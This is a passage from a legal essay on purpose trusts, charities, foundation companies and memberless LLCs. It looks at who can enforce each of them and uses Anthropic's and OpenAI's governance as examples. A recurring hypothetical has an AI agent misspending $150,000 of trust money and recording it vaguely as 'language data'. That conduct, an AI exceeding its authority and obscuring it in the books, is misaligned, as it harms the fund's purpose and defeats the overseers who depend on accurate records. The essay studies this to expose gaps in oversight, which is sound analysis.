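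Criminal law provides some protection if the trustee and the enforcer collude. For the purposes of theft, Part VIII treats the trust property as belonging to others, even when the trust has no beneficiary, except for any share that the trustee or enforcer actually owns. A trustee and enforcer who divide the fund between them can therefore be guilty of theft. A prosecutor doesn't need standing under the trust, but does need to find out what they did. An honest but foolish payment for the wrong purpose is not theft.

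The founder can also help at the outset by appointing a second enforcer or authorizing an outsider to sue a negligent one. If the trust is meant to provide translations to a hospital, the hospital would be a sensible choice because it has its own reason to want the trust to keep working.

### Following the $150,000

Suppose the founder of the translation business puts its $400,000 into a STAR trust. A licensed trust company is the trustee, and the founder's cousin is the enforcer and has a duty to enforce the trust. The trustee gives the AI agent access to the bank account, and the agent spends $150,000 on something outside the trust's purpose.

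The cousin probably won't notice at first, because nobody owes the cousin a quarterly payment that could go missing. Part VIII also does not require the trustee to send reports to the enforcer at fixed intervals, so the cousin has to ask for them.

If the cousin does ask, the payment should appear in the record that the trustee must keep of every use of trust property, but that record may depend on the agent's own bookkeeping. A $150,000 entry marked "language data" would look normal for a translation business. To find out what the money bought, the cousin would have to request the invoice and perhaps contact the recipient.

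The cousin can then demand an explanation from the trustee. If the trustee refuses to repay the $150,000, the cousin can sue to make it restore the money to the fund. The agent's lack of assets doesn't prevent this, because the trust company owned the money and was responsible for it. A licensed trust company is also much more likely than an AI agent to be able to pay. The cousin may also have a claim against the recipient, if the beneficiary of an ordinary trust would have one. To prevent further misuse, the cousin could ask the court to order the trustee to keep to the trust's purpose.

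The claim could still fail if the trust document excuses the trustee from liability for ordinary carelessness, as the clause in *Armitage v Nurse* did. It might also cost too much to bring. If the cousin has an even chance of recovering the full $150,000, and the fund would bear $80,000 in costs whatever the outcome, suing would lose the fund $5,000 on average. A responsible enforcer could reasonably decide not to sue. After *AA v JTC*, a cousin worried about blame could ask the court to approve that decision.

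If the cousin never asks, the best remaining hope is a change of trustee. A new trustee might find the payment while taking over the records, and would have standing to sue the old one.

The claim is harder if the trust owns shares in a company that runs the business. The $150,000 then belongs to the company, so the payment appears in the company's books, and the trust's record may show only a shareholding. The enforcer has a right to information about the trust and its administration, but the wording doesn't make clear whether this includes the company's ledgers. The company would normally be the one to sue over its own money. The cousin would have to persuade the trustee to use its votes to replace whoever put the agent in charge, unless the trust document lets the enforcer give instructions, as the trust document in *AA v JTC* did. If neither route works, the cousin would need to show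 that the trustee broke its own duty by not supervising the company.

Anguilla, another British territory in the Caribbean, has made that last argument harder to make. The Government of Anguilla's *Minutes of the 44th Meeting of the Thirteenth Anguilla Executive Council* (2026) record the February 19 approval of a special trusts bill that introduced enforcers and restricted intervention by trustees. Trident Trust's *Anguilla Special Trusts* (2026), a fact sheet from a trust services company, dates its enactment to March 2026.

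Cayman and Anguilla both allow trusts for charitable and non-charitable purposes, and both require an enforcer. In Anguilla, the enforcer must ensure that the trustee follows the trust's purposes and terms, and both the enforcer and the trustee must keep records. Under Part VIII of the Cayman law, only the trustee has a duty to keep records. The Cayman law also expressly denies beneficiaries standing and lists who may sue an enforcer. Trident Trust mentions neither rule in its summary of the Anguillan act, so it is unsafe to assume that Anguilla copied them.

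The larger difference concerns trusts that hold company shares. In Anguilla the trustee generally may not intervene in the company's management, faces restrictions on voting and selling the shares, and can step in only in circumstances that the act prescribes. This suits a founder who wants the business left alone. But if an AI agent runs the company, the trustee usually commits no breach by leaving the agent alone, so the enforcer usually has no duty to enforce. The misspent $150,000 would give the Anguillan enforcer grounds to act only if it fell within one of those circumstances.

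### Could an AI system be the enforcer or the trustee?

An AI system almost certainly cannot be a STAR enforcer in its own name. Part VIII defines an enforcer as a "person" with standing, and the trustee is excused from going to court only if there is an enforcer with full capacity. The rest of the scheme also treats the enforcer as someone who can owe a fiduciary duty, appear in court and be guilty of theft.

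A company can be an enforcer, however, and Part VIII does not regulate how a corporate enforcer makes its decisions. A founder could therefore appoint a company that owes the duty but lets an AI system review the trustee's records and decide when to sue. Such a company might not be "fit" to enforce the trust, but a court would consider this only if the trustee or another enforcer raised it. The founder could even appoint a company run by the same AI agent that manages the business. Part VIII does not expressly forbid this, although a judge who learned of it would easily see the conflict of interest.

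The trustee's position is more secure, because an AI system cannot be the required trust company and a company run entirely by an AI system would first have to obtain a license. But Part VIII requires only that the trustee "be, or include" a licensed company. On that wording, an AI-run company could serve as a second trustee alongside the licensed one.

The founder can also give an AI-run company control without making it a trustee of the property, by granting it a power such as deciding which projects the trust pays for. The licensing rule in Part VIII does not apply to the holder of such a power, though other Cayman rules on financial business might. If the power carries any duty, Part VIII treats its holder as a kind of trustee, so the enforcer can demand information from the company and sue it for misusing the power. But unlike a licensed trust company, the AI-run company may have no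 money to pay a judgment.

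## Purpose trusts that own companies in the United States

Many American states also allow purpose trusts by statute, but lawmakers wrote the usual rules for trusts that care for pets and graves. Under those rules, a trust typically stops being enforceable after 21 years, and a court can take away money that the purpose doesn't need. Delaware has dropped both limits, and Oregon has dropped them for trusts that own businesses, so a founder in either state can place a company in a purpose trust permanently.

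### Rules written for pets and graves

Section 408 of the Uniform Trust Code covers trusts for the care of an animal, and section 409 covers trusts for other noncharitable purposes, including one that the trustee selects. Gary (2025), in *The Oregon Stewardship Trust*, traces both sections to "honorary trusts", the American counterpart of the unenforceable trusts that English courts tolerate. The code's official comments give as examples the upkeep of a cemetery plot and gifts to whatever objects of benevolence the trustee picks. Ann Cracherode's gift, which failed in England, would probably be valid under section 409.

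Under both sections, the trust document can name an enforcer, and if it doesn't, a court can appoint one. The Oregon Legislature's *Enrolled House Bill 2598* (2019) gives the enforcer the rights of a "qualified beneficiary", to whom a trustee must report. The enforcer can therefore demand information and take the place of the missing beneficiary in the code's definition of a breach of trust.

Someone still has to tell the court that the trust has no enforcer. Section 408 allows anyone with an interest in the animal's welfare to request an appointment, but section 409 has no such provision. The Minnesota Legislature's version of section 409, *Noncharitable Trust Without Ascertainable Beneficiary*, allows a person appointed by the court to enforce the trust if the trust document names nobody. It does not say who may request the appointment and, unlike Cayman law, does not require the trustee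 to apply.

A trust for animals can last until the last of them dies. For other purposes, the model code suggests a limit of 21 years but lets each state choose its own. Minnesota kept 21 years, as did Vermont in Vermont Statutes Online's *Noncharitable trust without ascertainable beneficiary*. Oregon chose 90 years in Oregon Revised Statutes' *Noncharitable trust without ascertainable beneficiary*. Under Illinois Compiled Statutes' *Noncharitable trust without ascertainable beneficiary*, a trust ends after 21 years at the latest, and any unspent property goes where the trust document directs or, if it gives no direction, to the founder, if alive.

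A court can also reduce the fund. Pennsylvania Statutes' *Noncharitable trust without ascertainable beneficiary* lets the trustee use the property only for its intended purpose, except for any amount that a court finds exceeds what the purpose requires. This surplus generally returns to the founder or the founder's successors. A court used this kind of power to cut the trust that the hotel owner Leona Helmsley left for her dog to $2 million. The power arose because older courts sometimes struck down extravagant trusts altogether, whereas reducing the fund lets the rest of the trust survive.

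Both limits suit a trust for a dog better than a trust that owns a company. The cost of feeding a dog is fairly predictable, but there is no obvious maximum to the money a business could use. Gary points out that the business's managers could argue that it needs everything in the trust, but they would still worry that a judge might disagree.

### Delaware removes the limits

Delaware's purpose trust statute, section 3556 of title 12 of its code, validates a trust for any declared purpose that is "not impossible of attainment". The section sets no time limit and gives courts no power to reduce an excessive fund. A Delaware trust can hold land directly for only 110 years, but this limit does not apply to shares in a company that owns land.

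As in the model code, the trust document can name an enforcer. If it doesn't, or if the last enforcer can no longer serve, the Court of Chancery, which hears Delaware's trust and company disputes, can appoint one. According to the text that Counsel Stack reproduces, a person with an interest in the trust's purpose "other than a general public interest" can petition the court to appoint or remove an enforcer. If a trust existed to supply translations to a hospital, the hospital could probably petition, but someone who merely approved of its purpose could not.

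A founder can take this right away in the trust document, and can also give one person exclusive standing to enforce the trust. An enforcer is a fiduciary unless the founder provides otherwise. The only person allowed to enforce the trust could therefore have no duty to act, and no outsider could ask the court to replace them. Cayman law would require the trustee to go to court in that situation, but section 3556 does not.

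Delaware Code's *Administration of charitable trusts or noncharitable purpose trusts; cy pres rule* (2023) also restricts changes to a trust's purpose. It allows modification by consent only if each serving enforcer agrees or does not object. If no enforcer is serving, section 3556 requires neither an enforcer's consent nor a beneficiary's. A vacancy therefore removes a person who could have blocked a change or sued. Northern Trust, a trust company, notes that Delaware revised the section in its Trust Act 2025.

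South Dakota's statute also has no time limit, though courts can still reduce the fund. Gary writes that the statute excuses purpose trusts from filings, reports and accountings unless a court orders them. An enforcer may therefore have to go to court before seeing the evidence needed to support a claim.

### Oregon divides the work among three roles

Organically Grown Company is an Oregon produce distributor that began as a farmers' cooperative in the 1970s. Its founders wanted to retire without selling to a buyer who might abandon its commitment to organic farming. In 2018 the company set up a Delaware purpose trust, because Oregon purpose trusts were limited to 90 years and exposed the fund to cuts. Oregon passed a statute for "stewardship trusts" the following year. Gary drafted the statute with a company executive and two of the company's lawyers, so her account is sympathetic.

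*Stewardship trust*, a section of the Oregon Revised Statutes, requires a stewardship trust to have a business purpose and allows it to own all or part of a company. The trustee is the legal owner of the shares. A stewardship committee of at least three members votes the shares, so it can choose the company's directors. It can also direct the trustee in other matters. A trust enforcer makes sure that the trustee and the committee follow the trust's purpose and terms. Nobody can hold two of these roles at once.

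| Role | Who appoints | Who can remove | Who provides information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustee | The founder at first, then the committee | The committee, with or without cause | The committee, at least once a year |
| Trust enforcer | The founder, or a procedure in the trust document; a court if nobody is serving | The committee, with or without cause | The committee, at least once a year, and the trustee |
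| Committee member | The founder, or a procedure in the trust document; then the enforcers unanimously; then a court | All the other members, unanimously | Nobody has an express duty, but the committee can question the directors it elects |

These are mostly default rules. The most dangerous one lets the committee dismiss the enforcer who is supposed to supervise it. The committee must notify the enforcer first but doesn't need a reason. It cannot choose the replacement unless the trust document allows this, and Gary recommends a separate procedure for most trusts. Without such a procedure, the court must name a new enforcer if nobody is serving. A founder can use the trust document to remove the committee's power to dismiss the enforcer.

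The choice of enforcer matters even more because the committee and the enforcers can rewrite or end the trust if they all agree. A committee that had lost interest in organic farming could therefore abandon that purpose with the enforcers' consent.

The trustee is a weak check. It must follow the committee's directions unless they are manifestly contrary to the trust's terms or it knows they would be a serious breach of duty, and it is liable only for willful misconduct. The stewardship section gives committee members no similar protection, so a careless committee member is a more promising defendant than a careless trustee.

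Oregon lets the founder decide who sits on the committee. At Organically Grown, which still has its Delaware trust, five groups elect the equivalent body: employees, farmers, customers, investors, and community allies such as nonprofits. Employees can vote only after working there for three years and passing a written test on the company's governance and mission. Giving these groups a vote partly makes up for the lack of a beneficiary, because a farmer will notice if the company stops buying their produce, even without reading its accounts.

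### Patagonia

Human directors and executives run both Patagonia and Anthropic. Their trusts show how a purpose trust can hold control rights over a company, but they offer no evidence about how an AI manager would behave.

In September 2022 the Chouinard family split its shares in Patagonia, the outdoor clothing company, between two new owners. Patagonia announced that all the voting stock would go to the Patagonia Purpose Trust and all the nonvoting stock to the Holdfast Collective, an environmental nonprofit. The voting stock is 2% of the total and the nonvoting stock 98%, according to Fibre2Fashion's *US firm Patagonia's founder gives company away to protect the planet* (2022). The trust therefore controls the company, while the collective receives the profits that the company doesn't reinvest.

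Family members and their closest advisers oversee the trust, which approves board appointments and changes to the company's charter (Fortune, 2022). One objection, made in a second Fortune article (2022), is that the family gave away the profits but kept control. Fifty by Fifty (2022), an employee-ownership initiative, asked who could enforce the purpose if the trustees lost focus or resolve.

The trust has an independent "Protector" with power to monitor it and enforce its purpose, according to Fast Company Middle East. The company whose stock the trust holds also argues that the trustees have no financial reason to depart from that purpose, because there are no individual beneficiaries and nobody can ever sell the stock. This is a fair answer to the fear of a sellout but less convincing about neglect, since the trustees also lose nothing by ignoring the purpose. The protector could help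 prevent neglect, provided the family cannot replace a protector who objects.

Unlike a company wholly owned by a purpose trust, Patagonia also has a shareholder, Holdfast, that wants money from the company. If executives waste company funds, Holdfast receives less. It cannot vote them out, but as a shareholder it may be able to bring a derivative suit.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, has given a purpose trust power over its board. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), the outside lawyers who helped design the trust, describe it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The trust relies on Delaware's section 3556, and its purpose matches the company's own, which includes developing advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

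Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed that October, describes the trust's special class of stock, which carries no right to profits but generally lets the trust elect and remove a majority of the directors. That majority is four of the seven directors, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), which cites the final prospectus. A company formed by the co-founders has 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, enough to fill the other three seats. The trustees choose their own successors and serve one-year terms, which they can renew indefinitely. One of the five trustee positions was vacant when Anthropic filed the prospectus.

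In 2023 the trust agreement let two kinds of claimant enforce the trust: Anthropic itself, and groups of stockholders who had held a large enough stake for long enough. Morley and colleagues also described three ways to make a major change to the trust:

- The trustees and the stockholders could agree to it.
- The trustees and the directors could agree to it, but only until the trust gained the power to elect most of the board.
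- A supermajority of stockholders could impose it without the trustees' consent, as a "failsafe".

These terms predate the public offering and may have changed. The second route should no longer be available, since the trust now elects a majority of the board. On the third route, the registration statement describes a new class of stock that gives employees other than the co-founders a vote on certain limited matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If that is right, company insiders now have a power that the 2023 terms gave to stockholders generally.

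The trust agreement was still not public in early October 2026, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post that urged the company to publish it. The post found no way in the corporate charter for other shareholders to override the trust, and inferred that any such mechanism must be in the unpublished agreement. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, also calls the trust opaque. Mowshowitz's criticism is that the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, with little to do with AI safety.

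Anthropic argues in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that directors need accountability and incentives to balance profit against the public benefit when a decision could have consequences far beyond the company. It says the trust's arrangements insulate trustees from any financial interest in Anthropic and make them independent enough to weigh profit and public benefit. The trustees can request information from the company, although the 2023 terms allowed it to refuse in some cases, such as to protect confidential customer information.

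Independence from shareholders leaves open who would act if the trustees neglected the purpose, and the two enforcers named in 2023 are poorly placed to do so. Anthropic's board would normally decide whether the company sues, and the trustees elect most of the board. Large stockholders have the money to sue, but they have much more reason to sue trustees who damage the share price than trustees who let the company take profitable risks with safety. A member of the public worried about those risks has only a general interest, which is not enough to ask for an enforcer under section 3556.

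### The translation business in Oregon and Minnesota

Suppose the founder of the translation business puts it into an LLC and gives the LLC to an Oregon stewardship trust. A bank is the trustee, the founder's cousin is the enforcer, and three former customers form the committee. They leave the AI agent in charge of the LLC, and it spends $150,000 of the $400,000 on something outside the business's purpose.

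The committee can respond without going to court. It votes the trust's interest in the LLC, so it can remove the agent and have the LLC pursue the recipient for the money.

If the committee does nothing, the cousin has to find out about the loss. The committee's annual report must list the trust's receipts, payments and property, but the trust may own only the LLC, so the report might list little else. The committee must also tell the cousin, as enforcer, the material facts needed to protect the trust's purposes, and the loss of more than a third of the money surely qualifies. This duty gives the cousin a stronger claim to information about the company than the Cayman statute does. But the committee can pass on only what it knows, and it may know nothing if the agent keeps the LLC's accounts and nobody checks them.

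The cousin probably cannot recover the money from the bank, which is liable only for willful misconduct. The cousin has a better chance against committee members who never looked at the accounts, because they owe fiduciary duties and may have savings. If they shared the loss equally, each would pay $50,000. That risk might make volunteers more attentive, or it might make them decline the job. The committee could dismiss the cousin before the claim progressed, but a replacement would have the same right to sue.

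Suppose the founder instead gives the $400,000 directly to a trustee in Minnesota, in trust to provide translations for small museums, and names no enforcer. The trust is valid for up to 21 years even though nobody can yet enforce it. The trustee lets the agent use the bank account, and the same $150,000 disappears.

A court-appointed enforcer would have a straightforward claim, because the trustee may use the money only for its intended purpose. Getting an enforcer appointed would be harder. The trustee knows that the post is empty but has a reason not to ask the court to fill it, because an enforcer could sue the trustee. The founder, while alive, could ask the court to appoint one. The museums might ask too, although section 409 doesn't expressly give them that right.

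After the founder's death, the heirs may have the strongest motive to pursue the trustee, because they could receive any money that a court considers surplus. The fund has $250,000 left. If the museums' translations need only $100,000, the heirs could ask for the other $150,000, and recovering the misspent money would increase the surplus to $300,000. The heirs would also have good reason to argue that the museums needed as little as possible.

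## Attorneys general, guardians and supervisors of bodies without owners

Charities have no owners, but a public official can sue on the public's behalf to enforce their purposes. In the United States, that official is usually the state attorney general. Private foundations in places such as Cayman and Jersey also have no owners. Many have no public official overseeing them, so the law relies on a guardian or supervisor whom the founder chooses.

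### What an attorney general can do

Most American charities are nonprofit corporations, which may earn money but may not distribute it to owners. A board of directors runs the corporation. Some nonprofits have members who elect the board, but many have no members, and their directors choose their own successors.

California's attorney general has primary responsibility for supervising charitable trusts, ensuring that charities follow their founding documents, and protecting their assets, according to the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. This authority extends to nonprofits incorporated in another state if they do business or hold assets in California. The office can investigate a charity's transactions and demand records before filing a lawsuit, which a private claimant usually cannot do. It can also sue directors to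 recover money for the charity.

OpenAI (2026) argued in a court brief that under California law, only another director, a minimum number of members, or the attorney general can ask a court to remove a nonprofit's director. If that is correct, and a nonprofit has no members and its directors won't act against each other, only the attorney general can ask for a director's removal.

The attorney general also reviews major changes, such as moving a charity's business into a for-profit company. Because the attorney general might go to court to stop a transaction, they can often get the charity to accept conditions without suing.

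Members of the public generally cannot sue, because judges worry that charities would spend their money defending lawsuits from anyone who disliked how they were run. Donors are in a better position to sue than they used to be, at least in California, though a donor's right to do so was one of the main disputes in the OpenAI litigation.

### What two attorneys general obtained from OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. It created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 and moved its employees and nearly all of its intellectual property there. In 2024 it planned to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business.

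Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, opened a review on October 9, 2024. Under Delaware law she represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which in this case meant "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Her office hired outside lawyers and an investment bank, Moelis, and worked with Rob Bonta, the attorney general of California. OpenAI changed its plan in 2025 after pressure from both offices. The business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, but the nonprofit kept control of it. In late October 2025 both officials agreed not to object, on these conditions:

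| Subject | Delaware | California |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them | The same, for as long as the nonprofit holds a special class of stock |
| Safety decisions | Company directors may consider only the mission; a nonprofit committee can halt a release | The same |
| Separate directors | Within a year, at least two nonprofit directors must not sit on the company's board | The same |
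| Notice | Advance notice of significant governance changes | 21 days' written notice before the nonprofit consents to certain changes, including a change of control or mission |
| Regular information | None announced | Quarterly meetings with senior company staff, twice-yearly meetings with a nonprofit board committee, and timely information about operations |

California also obtained the right to hire experts to review those changes at the nonprofit's expense, and disputes go to the San Francisco Superior Court. Private enforcers often have trouble finding out what is happening and paying for advice, and this arrangement addresses both problems.

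The agreement is weaker after the notice arrives, because it does not give the attorney general an express veto. An official who objects to a change may have only three weeks to persuade OpenAI or go to court. The nonprofit's board can also give up the special stock on which its control depends. That would probably count as a change of control and trigger the notice, but the decision would still be the board's.

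The agreement also shows that an attorney general serves more than one constituency. Its first numbered term keeps the headquarters of both bodies in California and refers to OpenAI expanding there. Moving either headquarters out of the state requires the same 21 days' notice as changing the company's mission. Jobs in California are a reasonable concern for a California official, but they have little to do with whether a charity meant to benefit all of humanity is keeping to its purpose.

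Critics doubted that the nonprofit would use its powers. It received about 26% of the company, a stake worth $130 billion, but experts and advocates told CalMatters (2025) that the company could still make the decisions in practice. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The rule on separate directors does little to answer him, because it requires only two people who are not on both boards. Most of the nonprofit's directors can therefore supervise decisions that they made as directors of the company.

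### Elon Musk's right to sue

Elon Musk helped found OpenAI and gave it about $38 million between 2016 and 2020. He left its board in 2018 and later started a competing AI company, xAI. In August 2024 he sued, claiming among other things that OpenAI had broken a charitable trust by turning into a closed, profit-seeking business.

Musk wanted the court to block OpenAI's restructuring while the case went on. The federal judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, refused in March 2025 because it was a "toss-up" whether his donations had created a charitable trust, Law360 reported in *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. In May 2025 she addressed claims that Musk and Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director, had brought on the nonprofit's behalf as its supposed members (Gonzalez Rogers 2025, *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss*). According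 to OpenAI's brief, she dismissed those claims because Musk had no standing to seek remedies for the nonprofit.

His claim as a donor went further, for reasons the judge explained in January 2026 in the *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (FindLaw). Until 1964, only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust in California. That year, the state's supreme court held in *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons* that a person with a "special interest" in the trust, such as one of its trustees, could also sue. The court was partly concerned that one office would have difficulty handling all enforcement. It still wanted to protect charities from harassment, but it saw that danger mainly in suits by the general public.

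In 2005 a California appeals court let a donor sue over a gift for a professorship in heart and chest surgery at UCLA. The donor said the professorship had gone to someone unqualified.

The main American summary of trust law also changed. It is written by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and lawyers. The Restatement (Second) of Trusts, published in 1959, said that a settlor could not sue to enforce a charitable trust, but the third edition, in 2012, said that a settlor could. OpenAI argued that California had never adopted the change. Gonzalez Rogers disagreed, citing California courts that already relied on the newer edition, and held that Musk had standing both as a settlor and because of his special interest.

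OpenAI also objected that much of the money had passed through donor-advised funds. A donor to such a fund gets an immediate tax deduction and gives up ownership of the money, but can recommend which charity receives it. The judge held that Musk had not lost standing by using an intermediary, since he had advised the funds to give to OpenAI and they had done so. She thought a different ruling would make many charitable trusts much harder to enforce.

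Musk had standing to sue, but that did not settle what he could ask for. According to OpenAI, he originally wanted more than $100 billion from the nonprofit, payable to himself. Winning on those terms would have taken the money from the charity whose trust he was suing to enforce. In April 2026, three weeks before trial, he asked instead for the gains to go back to the nonprofit, for the removal of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, from its board, and for the reversal of the restructuring. OpenAI replied that recovering money for the nonprofit was the kind of claim the judge had already said he could not bring. OpenAI had an obvious interest in arguing this, but the difficulty with relying on donors is real, because the right to seek the remedy that would help the charity most may belong to someone else.

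On May 18, 2026, after three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation, a nine-person jury found that Musk had sued too late. The judge agreed and dismissed the claims (Fortune, 2026), so nobody decided whether OpenAI had broken a charitable trust. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*.

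Whether Musk sued in time depended on what he knew, or should have known, before August 2021. Altman had sent him draft terms for the for-profit subsidiary in 2018 and a draft announcement in 2019. Musk said he learned the full extent of the change only in 2023. An ordinary donor would find it even harder to notice a gradual change in time, and could rarely afford a case like this one. The ruling on standing helps such a donor, but it comes from a trial court, so other judges do not have to follow it.

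### How many people are watching

Two attorneys general spent more than a year reviewing OpenAI, one of the best-known companies in the world, and most charities will never get that much attention.

In *State Regulation and Enforcement in the Charitable Sector*, Lott, Boris and colleagues (2016) surveyed the state offices that regulate American charities. They counted about 355 lawyers and other staff in 48 jurisdictions, according to the extract in H2O, a library of online legal casebooks. The average was about seven per jurisdiction, but 31% of jurisdictions had less than one full-time position and only 19% had ten or more.

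A follow-up brief from the Urban Institute, a research organization that worked on the survey, found that offices' staffing levels were related to how much outreach and enforcement they did. Extra staff may not cause the extra enforcement, since a state that cares about charities may both hire more people and bring more cases. But an office with less than one full-time employee cannot examine many sets of accounts.

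The survey is now ten years old. Urban Institute's *Regulation of Nonprofits and Philanthropy Project*, the research project behind it, lists publications up to 2026, but the 2016 figures still appear to be the latest national count of staff.

### Guardians and supervisors

In European and offshore law, a foundation is a legal person with property and a purpose but no owners. The founder gives it assets and a written constitution, and a council or board runs it. It need not be a charity. Like a company, it owns its property itself, so the beneficiary principle does not apply, but it still needs someone to hold its council or board to account.

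Jersey's Foundations Law of 2009 requires every foundation to have a guardian, who must take reasonable steps to see that the council does its job. The guardian can require the council to account for how it has managed the assets and pursued the foundation's objects, and can bring a failure before the island's Royal Court. Beneficiaries have no interest in the assets and no general right to information. The law ordinarily bars the guardian from sitting on the council, but it lets the founder hold both roles.

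Guernsey's 2012 law requires a foundation to have a guardian only if it exists for a purpose or its constitution denies some beneficiaries information, because beneficiaries could not do the guardian's work themselves in those cases. The guardian must act in good faith and enforce the constitution and the purpose, through the Royal Court if necessary. A council member cannot be the guardian, which makes Guernsey's rule on independence the stricter one.

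In 2017 the Cayman Islands created the foundation company, a modified form of the ordinary Cayman company. It may not pay dividends to its members, and its memorandum must provide for what happens to any surplus when the company ends. If the memorandum permits, the company can continue without members as long as it has at least one supervisor. For this reason, some DAOs use foundation companies to hold property and sign contracts.

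A supervisor is a person, other than a member, who has the right to attend and vote at general meetings. The directors report to the supervisors much as they would to members. These reports may tell supervisors little, because Cayman law gives ordinary shareholders few automatic rights to inspect a company's books. A supervisor can go to the Grand Court, but the constitution largely determines the supervisor's other powers and whether there is any duty to use them. A careful founder would use the constitution to give the supervisor a right to see the accounts and bank records, a power to dismiss directors and a duty to act on misconduct, and to provide a way to replace a supervisor who dies.

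A STAR trust with only a purpose needs an enforcer with a duty to act, but a foundation company can meet its supervisor requirement by appointing someone who only attends one meeting a year and approves what is proposed. The company's secretary must be licensed or permitted to provide company management services in Cayman, so at least one regulated professional is involved. However, the secretary's role is to keep records, not to judge whether the directors spent money wisely.

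### Companies that Danish foundations own

Denmark offers some evidence on whether a board with no owner above it can supervise a business. Foundations control several of the largest Danish companies, including the brewer Carlsberg and the drug maker Novo Nordisk. Earlier studies found that these companies were about as profitable as others, even though nobody owns the foundations and their directors, who do not personally receive the profits, might be expected to let managers do as they like.

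Henry Hansmann and Steen Thomsen looked for an explanation in *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (2013), using data on 113 foundation-owned Danish companies from 2003 to 2008. They measured "managerial distance", or how separate the foundation is from the company's management, by combining several factors, such as how much the two boards overlap. Companies performed better where the distance was greater. They interpret this to mean that foundation directors who are separate from the business judge its managers more objectively, and so behave rather like owners even though they do not own the company.

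The result is an association, and the cause could run the other way, because a successful company tends to grow, take on outside investors and acquire a separate board. Boards also change slowly, so it is hard to compare the same company before and after a change over six years. The study measured business performance, but the complaint in a purpose case is often that the money went to the wrong thing, and a foundation could own a very profitable company and still neglect its purpose.

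Danish foundations of this kind also answer to a public authority, so the findings are weak evidence about a foundation that has only a private guardian. They still give reason to worry about arrangements where the same people sit on both boards. OpenAI's nonprofit would probably score low on managerial distance if it kept only the minimum of two separate directors. Jersey's exception for founders raises the same concern.

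### The translation business as a charity and as a foundation company

A business that sells translations is not a charity, so the founder cannot bring it under an attorney general's supervision just by choosing a nonprofit form. Suppose instead that the founder sets up a California charity to provide free translations for small museums, with $400,000, no members and three human directors. The directors let the AI agent use the bank account, and it spends $150,000 on something other than the translations.

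The attorney general can demand the records, sue the directors for the $150,000 and ask a court to remove them, but does not know about the loss. The charity's annual return, which the agent prepared, may show only a large payment for "language data". A state office with thousands of charities to watch will probably not ask about it unless someone complains. The museums might complain if the translations stopped, but they would have no reason to if the agent kept the translations going on the remaining $250,000.

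A donor who had given $50,000 specifically for museum translations could also sue, if the court followed Gonzalez Rogers. The donor would have to find out in time, and would pay for a lawsuit whose proceeds should go to the charity. Most donors would probably write to the attorney general instead, which costs nothing.

Suppose the founder instead puts the commercial business into a Cayman foundation company, drops the members and names a cousin as supervisor. The sole director, a friend of the founder, leaves everything to the agent. After the same $150,000 disappears, the cousin can ask the director to explain at a general meeting. If the constitution lets the cousin replace the director, the new director can have the company sue the friend for neglect and pursue the recipient. If it doesn't, the cousin may have to ask the Grand Court for help, which could use up much of the money the company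 hopes to recover.

If the cousin does nothing, no attorney general can step in, because the company is not a charity. If the memorandum names a museum to receive whatever is left when the company ends, the museum would lose $150,000 from its eventual share and have good reason to complain, much like the heirs who challenged the old purpose trusts. But under the Cayman statute, the museum has no right to see the accounts or challenge the director unless the founder included one in the constitution.

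## The argument that an LLC can exist without members

A Cayman foundation company that ceases to have members must still have at least a supervisor. American LLC statutes do not provide for one, because they rely on members to look after the company. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argues that some of these statutes nevertheless let an LLC continue after its last member leaves, with only software in charge. If he is right, a founder can use an ordinary business form to create an entity with no beneficiary, member, enforcer, guardian or supervisor.

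### Bayern's four steps

In 1986 the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen imagined a corporation that comes to own itself by buying back all its shares. *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (Bayern, 2014) proposed a practical way to get a similar result. Bayern's example was a program that runs a network of vending machines, takes payment in bitcoin and pays people to restock them. He thought it might charge less than its competitors because no owner would need a profit.

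Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets out the method in four steps:

1. A founder forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder has the LLC adopt an operating agreement under which it will act as a piece of software determines.
3. The founder transfers to the LLC any equipment and intellectual property that the software needs.
4. The founder withdraws, leaving the LLC with no members.

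An LLC without members is still a legal person and its operating agreement still governs it, so the software's decisions count as the LLC's decisions. Outsiders can still sue the LLC and the state can still regulate it, but no one inside the company oversees it.

The second step has drawn some criticism. Work by the legal scholar Lauren Scholz suggests that an agreement to follow whatever an algorithm decides may be too indefinite to enforce. Bayern replies that courts enforce much vaguer contracts, and that the founder can make the agreement as specific as necessary. Under the Delaware Code, the agreement binds the LLC even if the LLC never signed it, and can be valid with only one party. That provision doesn't mention an agreement whose only party has left.

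Most of the dispute is about the fourth step, because LLC statutes generally provide for a company to dissolve when it has no members.

### Can the operating agreement prevent dissolution?

An operating agreement can change an LLC statute's default rules but not its mandatory ones. Bayern's argument depends on which kind applies when the last member leaves.

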